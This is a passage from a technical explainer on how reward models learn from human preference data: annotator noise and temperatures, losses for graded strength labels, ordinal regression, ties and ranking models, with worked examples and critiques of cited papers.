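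The reason is that a model that assumes mistakes are rare gives too much weight to each one. Suppose either A is better by 2 or B is better by 2, and the truth is A. By chance, the annotator picks B in three judgments out of five. The odds that B is better are then e^(2/T) to 1. If the model assumes T = 4, they are about 1.6 to 1, which a few more judgments can reverse. At T = 1 they are 7.4 to 1, and at T = 0.25 they are nearly 3,000 to 1. The paper proves more generally that the probability the model gives to a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever the coefficient, so assuming too much noise does little harm.

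This asymmetry depends on limits on the size of the rewards, and in the grid worlds the researchers chose the set of possible rewards in advance. A reward model without such limits would compensate for a wrong shared temperature by rescaling all its reward gaps. Rescaling can't fix an error in one annotator's temperature relative to the others', so the result is more relevant to errors of that kind. If the model gives a careless annotator too low a temperature, their mistakes have too much influence.

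An annotator's temperature may also depend on the question. A nurse may judge answers about medication more consistently than answers about Python. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) used simulated annotators whose expertise varied by situation. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Daniels-Koch and Freedman gave these expertise levels to the methods they tested and left estimating them from choices for later work. Czempin and colleagues addressed that problem in 2025 with a model that jointly learns the reward and each annotator's expertise in each situation. They assumed that nobody gives reversed labels and used a trusted set of comparisons to decide which version of the model to keep.

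Letting expertise vary by question makes the model more realistic but harder to identify. If the nurse has separate temperatures for medication and Python questions, agreement with colleagues about medication no longer helps to interpret the nurse's judgments about Python. Each subject then needs its own shared comparisons.

### Why some noise is useful

A moderately noisy annotator can be more informative than a very careful one, because the size of the gap between two responses can be inferred only from mistakes.

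Fisher information measures how much one judgment reveals about D. To calculate it, take the rate at which the choice probability p changes with D, square it, and divide by the variance of a single choice. The rate is p(1 − p)/T and the variance is p(1 − p), so

information about D = p(1 − p) / T²

After n judgments, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × information). The table gives the values for a gap of 1.

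| Temperature | Picks better response | Information per judgment | Judgments for a standard error of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005 | about 3,500 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.42 | 38 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 81 |
| 4 | 56% | 0.015 | about 1,040 |

The figure for T = 0.1 is too optimistic, because in 3,500 judgments this annotator would most likely make no mistakes, and the data would then set no upper limit on the gap.

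Each judgment provides the most information when T is about D/2.4, where the annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time, so the best annotator depends on the gap D. For a gap of 2, the careful annotator from the beginning of this section (T = 1) provides seven times as much information per judgment as the noisy one (T = 4). For a gap of 6, the noisy annotator provides almost four times as much as the careful one.

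In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a method for deciding which annotator to ask. The learner keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each new pair, it calculates how much an answer from each annotator is expected to improve that distribution, then asks the one with the largest expected improvement. They found that this was often one of the less rational annotators, and that the method beat always asking the most rational one. They also warn against the common shortcut of choosing the question that rules out the most possibilities, because it favors the most consistent annotators, whose answers rule out a lot without necessarily making the estimate more accurate.

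This isn't a reason to hire careless annotators, because Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner already knows each annotator's temperature. Otherwise, a mistake could mean either a small gap or a noisy annotator. A developer who wants only the right order should still prefer careful annotators.

The noise must also depend on the gap, so that mistakes become rarer as the gap grows. Mistakes from random clicks are equally common at every gap. An annotator with T = 1 who answers one question in five by clicking at random corresponds to an η of 0.9 in Crowd-BT. For a gap of 6, each of their judgments contains nearly 60 times less information than it would without the random clicks, because those clicks now cause almost all their mistakes.

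### Temperatures for prompts

Responses to a vague prompt are harder to judge than responses to a precise one, so Khorasani and colleagues give each prompt its own scale, q, in a method called UNM-DPO. The method is a version of direct preference optimization, so D here is the reward gap implied by how far training has shifted the policy toward one response and away from the other. Each comparison also has a strength label, which sets a margin m, the amount by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. The margin is 1, 2 or 3, depending on how strongly the annotators preferred the response.

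Khorasani and colleagues tried two ways to combine the scale with the margin. Each loss is the negative logarithm of one of these expressions:

advantage-only: sigmoid(D/q − m)

whole-residual: sigmoid((D − m)/q)

Suppose a prompt has a scale of 2 and a pair has a margin of 2. Under the advantage-only version, the reward gap must exceed 4 to satisfy the margin. Under the whole-residual version, the gap must exceed only 2, and the loss penalizes a shortfall more gently than it would on a prompt with a scale of 1. The whole-residual version is appropriate if a strength label such as "much better" means a fixed difference in reward, and the advantage-only version is appropriate if it means a difference that is large compared with the annotator's uncertainty on that prompt.

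Margins may resolve the ambiguity between gaps and noise, because they are known numbers in units of reward. Khorasani and colleagues prove exactly when this works for the whole-residual version. Let the score of a comparison be (D − m)/q. If all the scores for a prompt are known, they determine q unless each response can be assigned a number so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared.

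In an example with three responses, A's reward is 1.5 higher than B's, B's is 1.5 higher than C's, and the scale q is 2. If all three margins are 1, the scores are 0.25 for A over B, 0.25 for B over C and 1 for A over C. Adding the first two scores and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −0.5. This equals −1/q, so q must be 2. If the margin for A over C is 2 instead, its score becomes 0.5, and the same calculation gives zero for any value of q. The margins are then the differences between numbers assigned to the responses (2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C), so changing the rewards can offset any change in q and leave the scores the same.

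The theorem therefore implies that comparisons of different responses give information about the scale only when the margins fail to add up in this way. If strength labels measured distance perfectly, the margins would always add up, and these comparisons would not help.

The theorem's condition rarely holds in practice. Khorasani and colleagues found that it held for none of the 6,765 prompts in the HelpSteer2 training dataset and for 12 of the 22,756 in HelpSteer3. Even for those 12, the scores are quantities inside the model that can't be observed directly in annotators' answers.

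The method therefore estimates the scale indirectly. Khorasani and colleagues divide the prompts into five groups and train five preliminary policies, each on four of the groups. They measure the gap each policy gives to comparisons from the group left out of its training. They then train a small network to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt, with larger scales for prompts where the measured gaps tend to fall short of the margins. They freeze this network before training the final policy.

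They tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter model and used a separate reward model to compare its responses with those of a model trained with ordinary DPO. Some versions of the method also divide each response's contribution to D by the response's length.

| Version | Win rate against DPO, 400 prompts | Same, 800 other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Margins only | 58.1% | 54.8% |
| Advantage-only | 54.5% | 53.3% |
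| Whole-residual | 59.4% | 55.8% |
| Length-normalized, same scale for every prompt | 62.0% | 56.6% |
| Length-normalized whole-residual | 68.0% | 65.3% |

Without length normalization, learning a scale for each prompt made little difference on this model, although it raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model on the 800 prompts from 51% to 56% or 57%. It helped more with length normalization, where the version with learned scales beat the version with a constant scale 57.7% of the time in a direct comparison on the 800 prompts (95% confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). Each result comes from a single random seed, so the interval doesn't cover variation between training runs.

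The better win rate suggests that the scale is a useful training setting, but it doesn't show that the scale measures how noisy a particular prompt is. Khorasani and colleagues warn that the scale may reflect annotators' uncertainty, but also the difficulty of the task, unclear instructions or errors by the preliminary policies. They prove that two otherwise similar prompts can get different scales because response lengths vary more on one than on the other, which is one reason for the length normalization. In another example, two prompts fall short of the margin or exceed it by exactly the same amount, yet the fitting procedure can still lower its loss by giving them different scales.

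### Noise or different values?

Giving each annotator a temperature assumes that everyone has the same rewards. If people want different things, the model can treat differences in their values as noise.

Suppose most annotators prefer accurate answers to warm ones, and one annotator prefers warm answers. Every annotator has a temperature of 1 and a gap of 2 between the responses in each pair, but on a quarter of the pairs this annotator favors the opposite response from the majority. They then choose the majority's preferred response 69% of the time instead of 88%. The model fits this with a temperature of 2.5 for that annotator, which reduces their influence on the rewards. If they favored the opposite response on half the pairs, the model would treat their choices as random. If they did so on three quarters, their signed trust would be negative, and the method would count their sincere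 choices as evidence for the responses they rejected.

Tests of annotator temperatures so far provide little evidence about this problem. Hosseini and colleagues gave all their simulated annotators the same reward. The real tasks used by Chen, Jin and their colleagues, such as comparing the populations of two countries, have answers that depend little on anyone's values, unlike many choices between chatbot responses.

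Developers could check this assumption. If two annotators differ only in temperature, the log-odds of their choices should have the same ratio on every pair. Suppose a careful annotator picks A over B 88% of the time and C over D 95% of the time. If a noisier annotator picks A 73% of the time, they should pick C about 82% of the time. A rate of 60%, or a consistent preference for D, would mean that the two have different rewards or that their noise varies from question to question. Economists use the same idea to test whether two groups of travelers differ only in scale.

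The kidney study described earlier fails this test. Participants split almost evenly on one controversial comparison, but many held firm, opposing views. If they shared the same rewards and all had positive temperatures, they should all lean toward the same patient. Negative trust can't explain the split either, because nearly all the participants agreed on the easy comparisons. No single number per person fits both results, so the participants had different values, at least about that dilemma.

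Repeating questions can show which of the two explanations fits an individual annotator. In the example above, the annotator who prefers warmth would repeat their own choices 79% of the time. An annotator who shared the majority's rewards and really had a temperature of 2.5 would do so 57% of the time. With 20 repeated pairs, each rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so the difference would often be visible. If the other annotators share the majority's rewards and have a temperature of 1, both of these annotators would agree with them about 64.5% of the time, so agreement with others can't be used to distinguish the two cases.

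A model can also let both rewards and noise vary between groups of annotators. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) sorts judgments into "value groups" using people's written reasons, an expert-written list of values, or traits such as age and ethnicity. Its model for pairwise comparisons gives each group its own rewards and temperature, so it need not treat a minority's consistent disagreement as noise.

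But if the network is flexible enough to rescale one group's rewards separately, it again can't distinguish reward gaps from noise within each group. The model of Parappan and Henao can show that two groups prefer different responses, but a larger reward gap in one group doesn't show that its members care more. Annotators' temperatures are comparable because the model shares rewards between them, and it can share less when their values differ more.

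## How are graded answers such as "slightly better" used in training?

A temperature for each annotator still has to be estimated from choices alone. Many annotation forms also include a question about how much better the chosen response is, and the answers can distinguish weak preferences from strong ones even when the choices are equally consistent. For example, a careful annotator will always pick the text without the typo and the safe medical answer, but may call the first "slightly better" and the second "much better". To train on these labels, developers have to assume what each one means for the reward gap, and the common methods make different assumptions.

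### The labels in use

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its second family of language models, describes a four-level scale. Annotators picked one of two responses and then marked it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better, with "unsure" included in the last level. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons. As the chat model improved, annotators used the strongest label less and the weakest more, because two good responses are harder to choose between.

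The six grades that Wang and colleagues used for HelpSteer3 ("much better", "better" and "slightly better" in each direction) come from its predecessor, HelpSteer2. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) also gave annotators a seventh option for pairs in which neither response is valid. They left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

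Annotators' labels are filtered and averaged before training. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used the same filter as for HelpSteer3, keeping the three most similar labels for each pair and discarding the 10% of pairs where these differed by more than 2. They then averaged the three labels and discarded the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Weighted kappa rose from 0.49 for the raw labels to 0.88, so annotators agreed on strength much less than the final dataset suggests.

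Removing the zeros also changes the reward scale. Given the limit of 2, an average can round to zero only if annotators chose different responses and each called their choice slightly better. Suppose three annotators judge each pair, each picks A 70% of the time, and all say "slightly better". If the developer keeps only unanimous pairs, A wins 93% of them. The fitted reward gap is then 2.5 instead of 0.85, about three times too large.

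### Distance, weight or probability

Write D for the predicted reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response. Developers commonly use one of three losses:

margin loss = −log sigmoid(D − m)

scaled loss = −m · log sigmoid(D)

soft-label loss = −p · log sigmoid(D) − (1 − p) · log sigmoid(−D)

Meta introduced the margin loss in Llama 2, with margins m of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in one version. Wang and colleagues introduced the scaled loss, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traces the soft-label loss to Apple's 2024 report on its foundation models and gives example probabilities p of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65.

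The table compares them for the strongest label, with a margin of 3, a weight of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The "push" is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap widens, and a negative push narrows the gap.

| Loss | Strength treated as | Loss at D = 1 | Push at D = 1 | Push at D = 4 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | Ignored | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.02 | None |
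| Margin | Distance in reward | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 | None |
| Scaled | Weight of the example | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.05 | None |
| Soft label | Choice probability | 0.36 | 0.22 | −0.03 | 2.94 |

With a margin of 3, the loss stays high until the gap between the two responses' rewards is well above 3. Using a margin makes sense if "much better" means a fixed distance in reward. But the margin is only a soft minimum for the gap, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

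Giving a comparison a weight of 3 has the same effect as including it three times. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't require the gap between the two scores to reach any particular size. Three identical picks for A have no best-fitting gap, just as a single pick has none, so the weight mainly determines which pairs the network fits when it can't fit them all.

Only the soft label gives a single pair a finite target. The loss is lowest when sigmoid(D) equals p, so a probability of 0.95 gives a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or 2.94. This loss equals the average loss over many judgments of a pair for which annotators pick the better response 95% of the time. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that measuring such a probability directly takes 81 to 97 judgments per pair when it lies between 0.3 and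 0.7 and the estimate must be within 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. A strength label requires much less annotation, but it can replace these judgments only if the developer knows what probability it stands for.

The probabilities usually assigned to graded answers are guesses, and 0.95 for "much better" may be too high. The small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* implied reward gaps of only 1.7 for "much better" and 0.9 for "slightly better", while the example probabilities give gaps of 2.9 and 1.1.

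The losses can give very different results when annotators disagree. Suppose five annotators call A much better than B and five call B slightly better than A. Plain Bradley-Terry fits a reward gap of 0, while soft labels give a gap of 0.41 in favor of A, margins give 1.0 and weights give 1.1.

### Margins and weights in practice

Meta tested margins on the reward model for helpfulness. The table shows, for each strength label, how often the model scored the chosen response higher on held-out comparisons.

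| Margins, strongest to weakest label | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The margins raised average accuracy by about half a point, with the largest gains on the strongest label.

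The first row is more informative about the labels themselves, because that model never saw them in training. It still predicted choices much better when annotators reported a strong preference. This is better evidence that the labels carry information than the HelpSteer3 audit described earlier, which relied on a filter that removes disagreements. If noise in annotators' choices were the only source of error, the four accuracies would correspond to gaps of 1.3, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2. The top label would then be much further from the second than the second is from the third, whereas Meta spaced its margins evenly.

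Margins also pushed reward scores toward two extremes, more so with the larger margins, and *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts in the distribution. The formula helps explain the effect. If nine out of ten annotators pick A and all ten call their choice "significantly better", the plain loss fits a reward gap of 2.2, while a margin of 3 widens it to 5.1. Pairs with the weakest label have a margin of 0, so their gaps are not widened directly.

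Meta later dropped the margin. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that the margin helped less as the amount of data grew. Meta still filtered out pairs with similar responses, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero.

Wang and colleagues compared the losses using a 70-billion-parameter model and the same HelpSteer2 comparisons. They trained with each loss both from scratch and from a model that had learned to predict annotators' helpfulness ratings. The scores below are from RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons with known answers.

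| Loss | From scratch | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss had the highest overall score both times, and it was the only one to improve on the ratings model, which had scored 93.0 before any training on comparisons. But among the models trained from scratch, the plain loss did best on reasoning (97.9, against 96.0 for the scaled loss) and the margin loss did best on safety.

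The advantage almost disappeared when language models were trained directly with DPO versions of the three losses. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the plain, margin and scaled versions scored 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±3 points. RewardBench counts only whether the better response gets the higher score, so a weight could improve that result by giving reliable comparisons more influence, without making the gaps between scores more accurate.

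HelpSteer2 provides some evidence that strength labels reflect how much better one response is than the other. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two, and the difference between the ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength label. When the final label was "much better", the ratings differed by 3 or 4 points 93% of the time. However, the same people gave the ratings and the label in one sitting, so they may have chosen the label to match the ratings.

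Developers can also estimate preference strength without asking annotators. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used the gap between reward models' scores for the two responses. On pairs with strong predicted preferences, adding margins alone helped little because the gaps were already large, but combining margins with soft labels worked well. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to judge role-playing dialogue and computed each margin from the model's own confidence.

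Lin and colleagues instead use predicted gaps to select training data. They had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. Its 12 verdicts all agreed on more than half of the pairs in the fifth with the largest predicted gaps, and on fewer than 40% in the fifth with the smallest. Training on pairs with large predicted gaps improved their reward models, but it also removes the close comparisons, whose mixed results show how large a gap is.

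### Learning the thresholds

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers set the numbers in margins, weights and soft labels by hand, without modeling how annotators pick a label. They propose ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories such as star ratings. It assumes that the annotator perceives the reward gap with some noise and chooses a label according to which thresholds the perceived gap exceeds. Training fits the thresholds together with the rewards.

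With logistic noise, this is the ordered logit model. Let the thresholds be c1, c2 and c3, from lowest to highest, and let D be the gap in favor of A. Then

P(A much better) = sigmoid(D − c3)

P(A better) = sigmoid(D − c2) − sigmoid(D − c3)

P(A slightly better) = sigmoid(D − c1) − sigmoid(D − c2)

P(about equal) = sigmoid(D + c1) − sigmoid(D − c1)

The labels in favor of B follow the same pattern, with −D in place of D. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3 and the true gap is 2. An annotator then says "much better" 27% of the time, "better" 35%, "slightly better" 20% and about equal 11%, and prefers B the remaining 8%. A gap of 2 falls between the second and third thresholds, so "better" is the most likely label, but noise often produces a different one.

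The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's label. For "much better", it is −log sigmoid(D − 3), which is exactly the margin loss with a margin of 3. Margins are therefore partly justified, because the margin loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the perceived gap exceeds a fixed amount. The two methods differ on weaker labels. With a margin of 1, a "slightly better" pair has a lower loss at a gap of 20 than at a gap of 2, although an annotator who perceived a gap near 20 would hardly have said "slightly". Ordinal regression also penalizes gaps that are too large for the label. With the thresholds above, its loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0 for "slightly better" and 2.25 for "better".

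"Much better" has no upper threshold, so its loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' rewards widens. Annotators can give this label both to a response that corrects a date and to one that avoids a lethal dose, and it distinguishes these cases no better than an ungraded choice would.

When the thresholds are learned, they can grow without limit. For a pair labeled "better", with a gap of 2 and the same thresholds, the loss is 1.04. Doubling every reward and threshold lowers it to 0.49, and multiplying them by ten lowers it to 0.007. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the model places every training pair between the right thresholds, scaling everything up always reduces the loss, so no finite solution is best. In their experiments, the thresholds kept growing throughout training unless the researchers limited them.

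The researchers therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. This also limits the rewards, because a reward gap much larger than the thresholds would fit the weaker labels badly. The strength of the penalty partly determines the reward scale. With a weak penalty, the thresholds jumped suddenly before settling, and the researchers excluded versions of the model saved during those jumps.

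*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead applies ordered levels to the reward model's output. For each response, the model assigns a probability to every possible rating, and annotators don't need to grade the difference between two responses.

### Does ordinal regression work better?

Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. They tested them on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which includes comparisons designed to be subtle. This gave 12 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark. They tried three versions of ordinal regression. The symmetric version uses the same thresholds whichever response is better, while the asymmetric version learns separate thresholds for each direction. The all-threshold version adds up a penalty for each threshold on the wrong side of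 the gap. The table shows averages of the overall scores they report.

| Method | Average score | Best in |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal, symmetric | 71.1% | 7 of 12 |
| Scaled | 69.4% | 2 of 12 |
| Margin | 69.1% | 1 of 12 |
| Ordinal, all-threshold | 68.0% | 1 of 12 |
| Ordinal, asymmetric | 67.6% | 0 of 12 |
| Soft label | 66.8% | 1 of 12 |

Symmetric ordinal regression did best overall, but not in every comparison. With the Zephyr model trained on HelpSteer2, it scored 76.8% on RewardBench, while soft labels scored 80.7%. With the Mistral model, the scaled loss scored highest on RewardBench for both datasets, and the margin loss scored highest on RM-Bench for HelpSteer3. The other two ordinal methods had lower average scores than the scaled and margin losses, so learning thresholds isn't enough by itself to beat the simpler methods. These benchmark comparisons don't include plain Bradley-Terry,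 and each result comes from a single random seed.

The symmetry assumption may not hold for this dataset. Wang and colleagues found that HelpSteer2 annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Either the second responses were better on average or annotators favored whichever response they read last. Asymmetric thresholds could correct for such an order bias, but they did worse on the benchmarks, perhaps because the extra parameters made them harder to learn.

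On RewardBench, symmetric ordinal regression ranked fewer pairs wrongly than plain Bradley-Terry (282 versus 433), and its mistakes were much smaller. When the models were wrong, the average gap in favor of the worse response was 3.83 with Bradley-Terry and 0.50 with ordinal regression. The largest gap fell from about 20 to 2.5.

Much of this drop could come from a difference in reward scale. The penalty on thresholds keeps the ordinal model's rewards small, while nothing comparable limits the plain model's rewards over several passes through a small dataset. Dividing all the plain model's rewards by 7.6 would produce the same 87% drop without changing any rankings. A fairer measure would divide the size of each model's mistakes by its typical reward gap on correctly ranked pairs. Rescaling can't explain the smaller number of mistakes, because it doesn't change which response scores higher.

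The researchers also measured how well each model predicts the strength label itself. They trained reward models on HelpSteer2 with the three simpler losses, froze the models, and fitted thresholds to their reward gaps.

| Method | Exact label, test data | Within one level, test data | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, thresholds fitted afterwards | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
| Margin, thresholds fitted afterwards | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
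| Soft label, thresholds fitted afterwards | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Ordinal, thresholds learned jointly | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that joint training is essential, but the three baselines probably did worse than a constant guess would. In HelpSteer2 as a whole, 22% of averaged labels are zero and another 33% are "slightly better" in one direction or the other, so always guessing zero would be exactly right about 22% of the time and within one level about 55% of the time. The likely explanation is overfitting, because the researchers fitted the thresholds to gaps on the same examples that had trained the reward models, and those gaps were probably much larger than the gaps on new examples. Fitting the thresholds on held-out data would better test whether joint training is necessary.

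In HelpSteer2, a zero comes from annotators who disagreed about which response was slightly better, but the ordinal model treats it as a judgment that the two responses are about equal. The experiments used 9,125 HelpSteer2 pairs, which matches the number Wang and colleagues had before they removed the zeros.

The paper's accuracy figures for the ordinal model vary a great deal with the data.

| Dataset | Data | Exact label | Within one level |
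|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Training | 60.2% | 95.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Test | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | Training | about 85% | about 95% |
| HelpSteer3 | Validation | about 55% | about 85% |

The main text highlights the HelpSteer3 validation figures. On HelpSteer2, the model's exact accuracy on new examples is half what it is on the training data, so the model has partly memorized the labels.

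Finally, the researchers corrupted some of the HelpSteer2 training labels. In one test, they moved labels one level up or down at random. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% without corruption, even when they moved every label. In the other, they replaced labels with random ones. Accuracy fell to 80.4% with 25% of labels replaced, 75.7% with 50%, and 53.2% with all of them, close to chance.

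The paper calls the first kind of noise systematic and concludes that learned thresholds absorb annotators' biases. The test doesn't show this, because the shifts went equally often in both directions, whereas an annotator who overuses the top label would shift labels in one direction. A shift of one level also can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B, so the labels kept most of their information about which response was preferred. The results do give a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance. Accuracy rose from 80.8% to 84.6% as the share of shifted labels increased from 75% to 100%, a difference larger than the average advantage of symmetric ordinal regression over scaled and margin losses.

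### Ties

Some forms allow annotators to say that two responses are equally good. In 1967, Rao and Kupper extended Bradley-Terry to allow for this, and Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, applied their model to RLHF. It has one extra parameter, θ, which is at least 1:

P(A wins) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + θ · e^r(B)) = sigmoid(D − log θ)

Swapping A and B gives P(B wins), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. This is the simplest ordered logit, with thresholds at −log θ and log θ. With θ = 2, the thresholds are ±0.69, and two equally good responses tie a third of the time.

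Roger Davidson proposed an alternative in 1970. In Davidson's model, the chances that A wins, that the two tie and that B wins are in the proportions

e^(D/2) : ν : e^(−D/2)

where ν controls how common ties are. With ν = 1, equally good responses again tie a third of the time. As the gap grows, ties become rare more slowly than in the Rao-Kupper model. At a gap of 3, Davidson's model gives a tie 18% of the time and Rao-Kupper 7%.

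Developers who don't record ties can drop tied pairs, or they can require annotators to pick one response, in which case those who see no difference may pick at random. The effect depends on the choice of model. The table shows the gap that plain Bradley-Terry would then learn, with θ = 2 and ν = 1.

| True gap | Rao-Kupper, ties dropped | Rao-Kupper, random picks | Davidson, ties dropped | Davidson, random picks |
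|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 3.62 | 2.80 | 3.00 | 1.93 |

Dropping ties makes the estimated reward gaps too large under the Rao-Kupper model, because it mostly removes cases in which the annotator was close to choosing the other response. It causes no bias under the Davidson model, because the odds of choosing A over B are still e^D, where D is the reward gap between them. Replacing ties with random picks shrinks the estimated gaps under both models.

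Liu and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper model and assume that annotators who see a tie choose either answer with equal probability. Under that assumption, they prove that the learned gap is too small by at most log((1 + θ²)/(2θ)), which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. If annotators instead follow whatever slight leaning they have, forced choices match sigmoid(D) exactly and there is no bias.

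HelpSteer2 provides some evidence about whether forced choices reflect real leanings, but not enough to settle the question. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. That might reflect real leanings, or it might result from the filter, which keeps only the three most similar labels. If five people chose at random between "slightly better" and "slightly worse", at least three would always agree.

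Liu and colleagues also propose a correction for datasets without ties. At each training step, they calculate the bias for the current gap and subtract it inside the loss. With θ = 5, the correction raised the accuracy of a 160-million-parameter model trained with DPO from 53.3% to 60.4% on held-out preferences. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with the correction beat ordinary DPO in 54% to 56% of decided comparisons, depending on which language model judged them.

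These gains don't show that the correction brought the gaps closer to their true sizes, because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, and correcting a gap's size doesn't change its sign. As described, the correction also seems to make the bias worse. The bias is negative when the gap is positive, so subtracting it enlarges the gap inside the loss, and the model then fits the data best with a smaller learned gap. With θ = 5 and a true gap of 1, ordinary training would learn a gap of 0.58 and the corrected version 0.33.

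To train on ties directly, Liu and colleagues asked two language models to find tied pairs in Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, which has more than 160,000 comparisons. One marked 847 pairs and the other 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. The model with ties did better against ordinary DPO as the share of tied pairs in the training set increased. But they set θ = 5, which implies that equally good responses tie 67% of the time and that responses with a gap of 3 still tie 19% of the time. Unless nearly all the gaps in the dataset are very large, that value predicts more ties than either language model found. They acknowledge that they had no human-labeled data with ties to test the method on.

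### What a threshold measures

Ordinal regression makes the same assumption about noise as plain Bradley-Terry, which is that T = 1. With the temperature written out, the chance that an annotator's perceived gap exceeds a threshold c is

sigmoid((D − c)/T)

Multiplying the gap D, the thresholds c and the temperature T by the same number doesn't change how often an annotator gives each label. For example, an annotator with a gap of 2, thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, and a temperature of 1 gives each label as often as one with a gap of 4, thresholds of 1, 3 and 6, and a temperature of 2. The learned thresholds are therefore in units of noise, just like the learned gaps.

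The same convention appears outside RLHF. In *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation* (2026), a decision maker expresses the strength of a preference as a number of cards. The model learns the thresholds between consecutive numbers, which can be unevenly spaced. It fixes the noise at a standard logistic error, so the distances between thresholds are also measured in units of the noise.

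This matters when annotators differ in how noisy they are. Suppose two annotators have the same reward gap of 2 for some pair and the same thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 3, but one has a temperature of 0.5 and the other has a temperature of 2. The table shows what happens if a developer fits each annotator's labels separately with T = 1.

| True temperature | Says "much better" | Fitted gap | Fitted thresholds |
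|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% | 4 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 2 | 38% | 1 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.5 |

The noisier annotator chooses "much better" three times as often as the other, although both feel the same preference and mean the same thing by the label. A margin or scaled loss would treat those extra "much better" labels as signs of stronger preference. The difference in noise also makes the two annotators' fitted thresholds differ by a factor of four.

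Dividing the fitted gap by the fitted top threshold cancels the noise and gives two thirds for both annotators, a ratio that can't be obtained from choices alone. But the ratio measures the gap against each annotator's own threshold for "much better", so it is comparable between people only if they apply that label at the same reward gap. Afsharrad and colleagues fit a single set of thresholds to averaged labels, so their model can't distinguish noisier annotators from those who use the labels differently.

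## What do rankings, money amounts and response times add?

A strength label depends on where each annotator draws the line between "better" and "much better". Other formats don't need such a line. Annotators can rank several responses or say how much money a better response is worth, and the annotation software can record how long each choice takes.

### Ranking several responses

The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. An annotator who ranks three responses first picks the best of the three, then the better of the remaining two. At each step, the chance of picking a response is proportional to e^r:

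P(A first, B second, C third) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C)) × e^r(B) / (e^r(B) + e^r(C))

Suppose responses A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The annotator picks A first 67% of the time and then B over C 73% of the time, so the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 49%. The reverse ranking has a probability of 2%. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) gives the formula for any number of responses, with one factor for each pick. With two responses there is only one pick, and the formula becomes Bradley-Terry.

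Ranking saves reading time. Four responses form six pairs, so an annotator who compares every pair separately reads 12 texts, while one who ranks the responses reads four. But ranking four responses takes only three picks, so it provides less information than six independent judgments.

A single ranking gives little information about preference strength. As with a single pairwise choice, the loss keeps falling as the gaps between rewards widen. Suppose a ranking puts A first, B second and C third, and other data fix the reward of A at 4 above that of C. The best-fitting reward for B is then 2.01 above C's, very close to halfway, whether B is A with a typo or C with one dangerous sentence removed. More rankings don't separate the size of the gaps from the amount of noise either.

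### Finding groups that disagree

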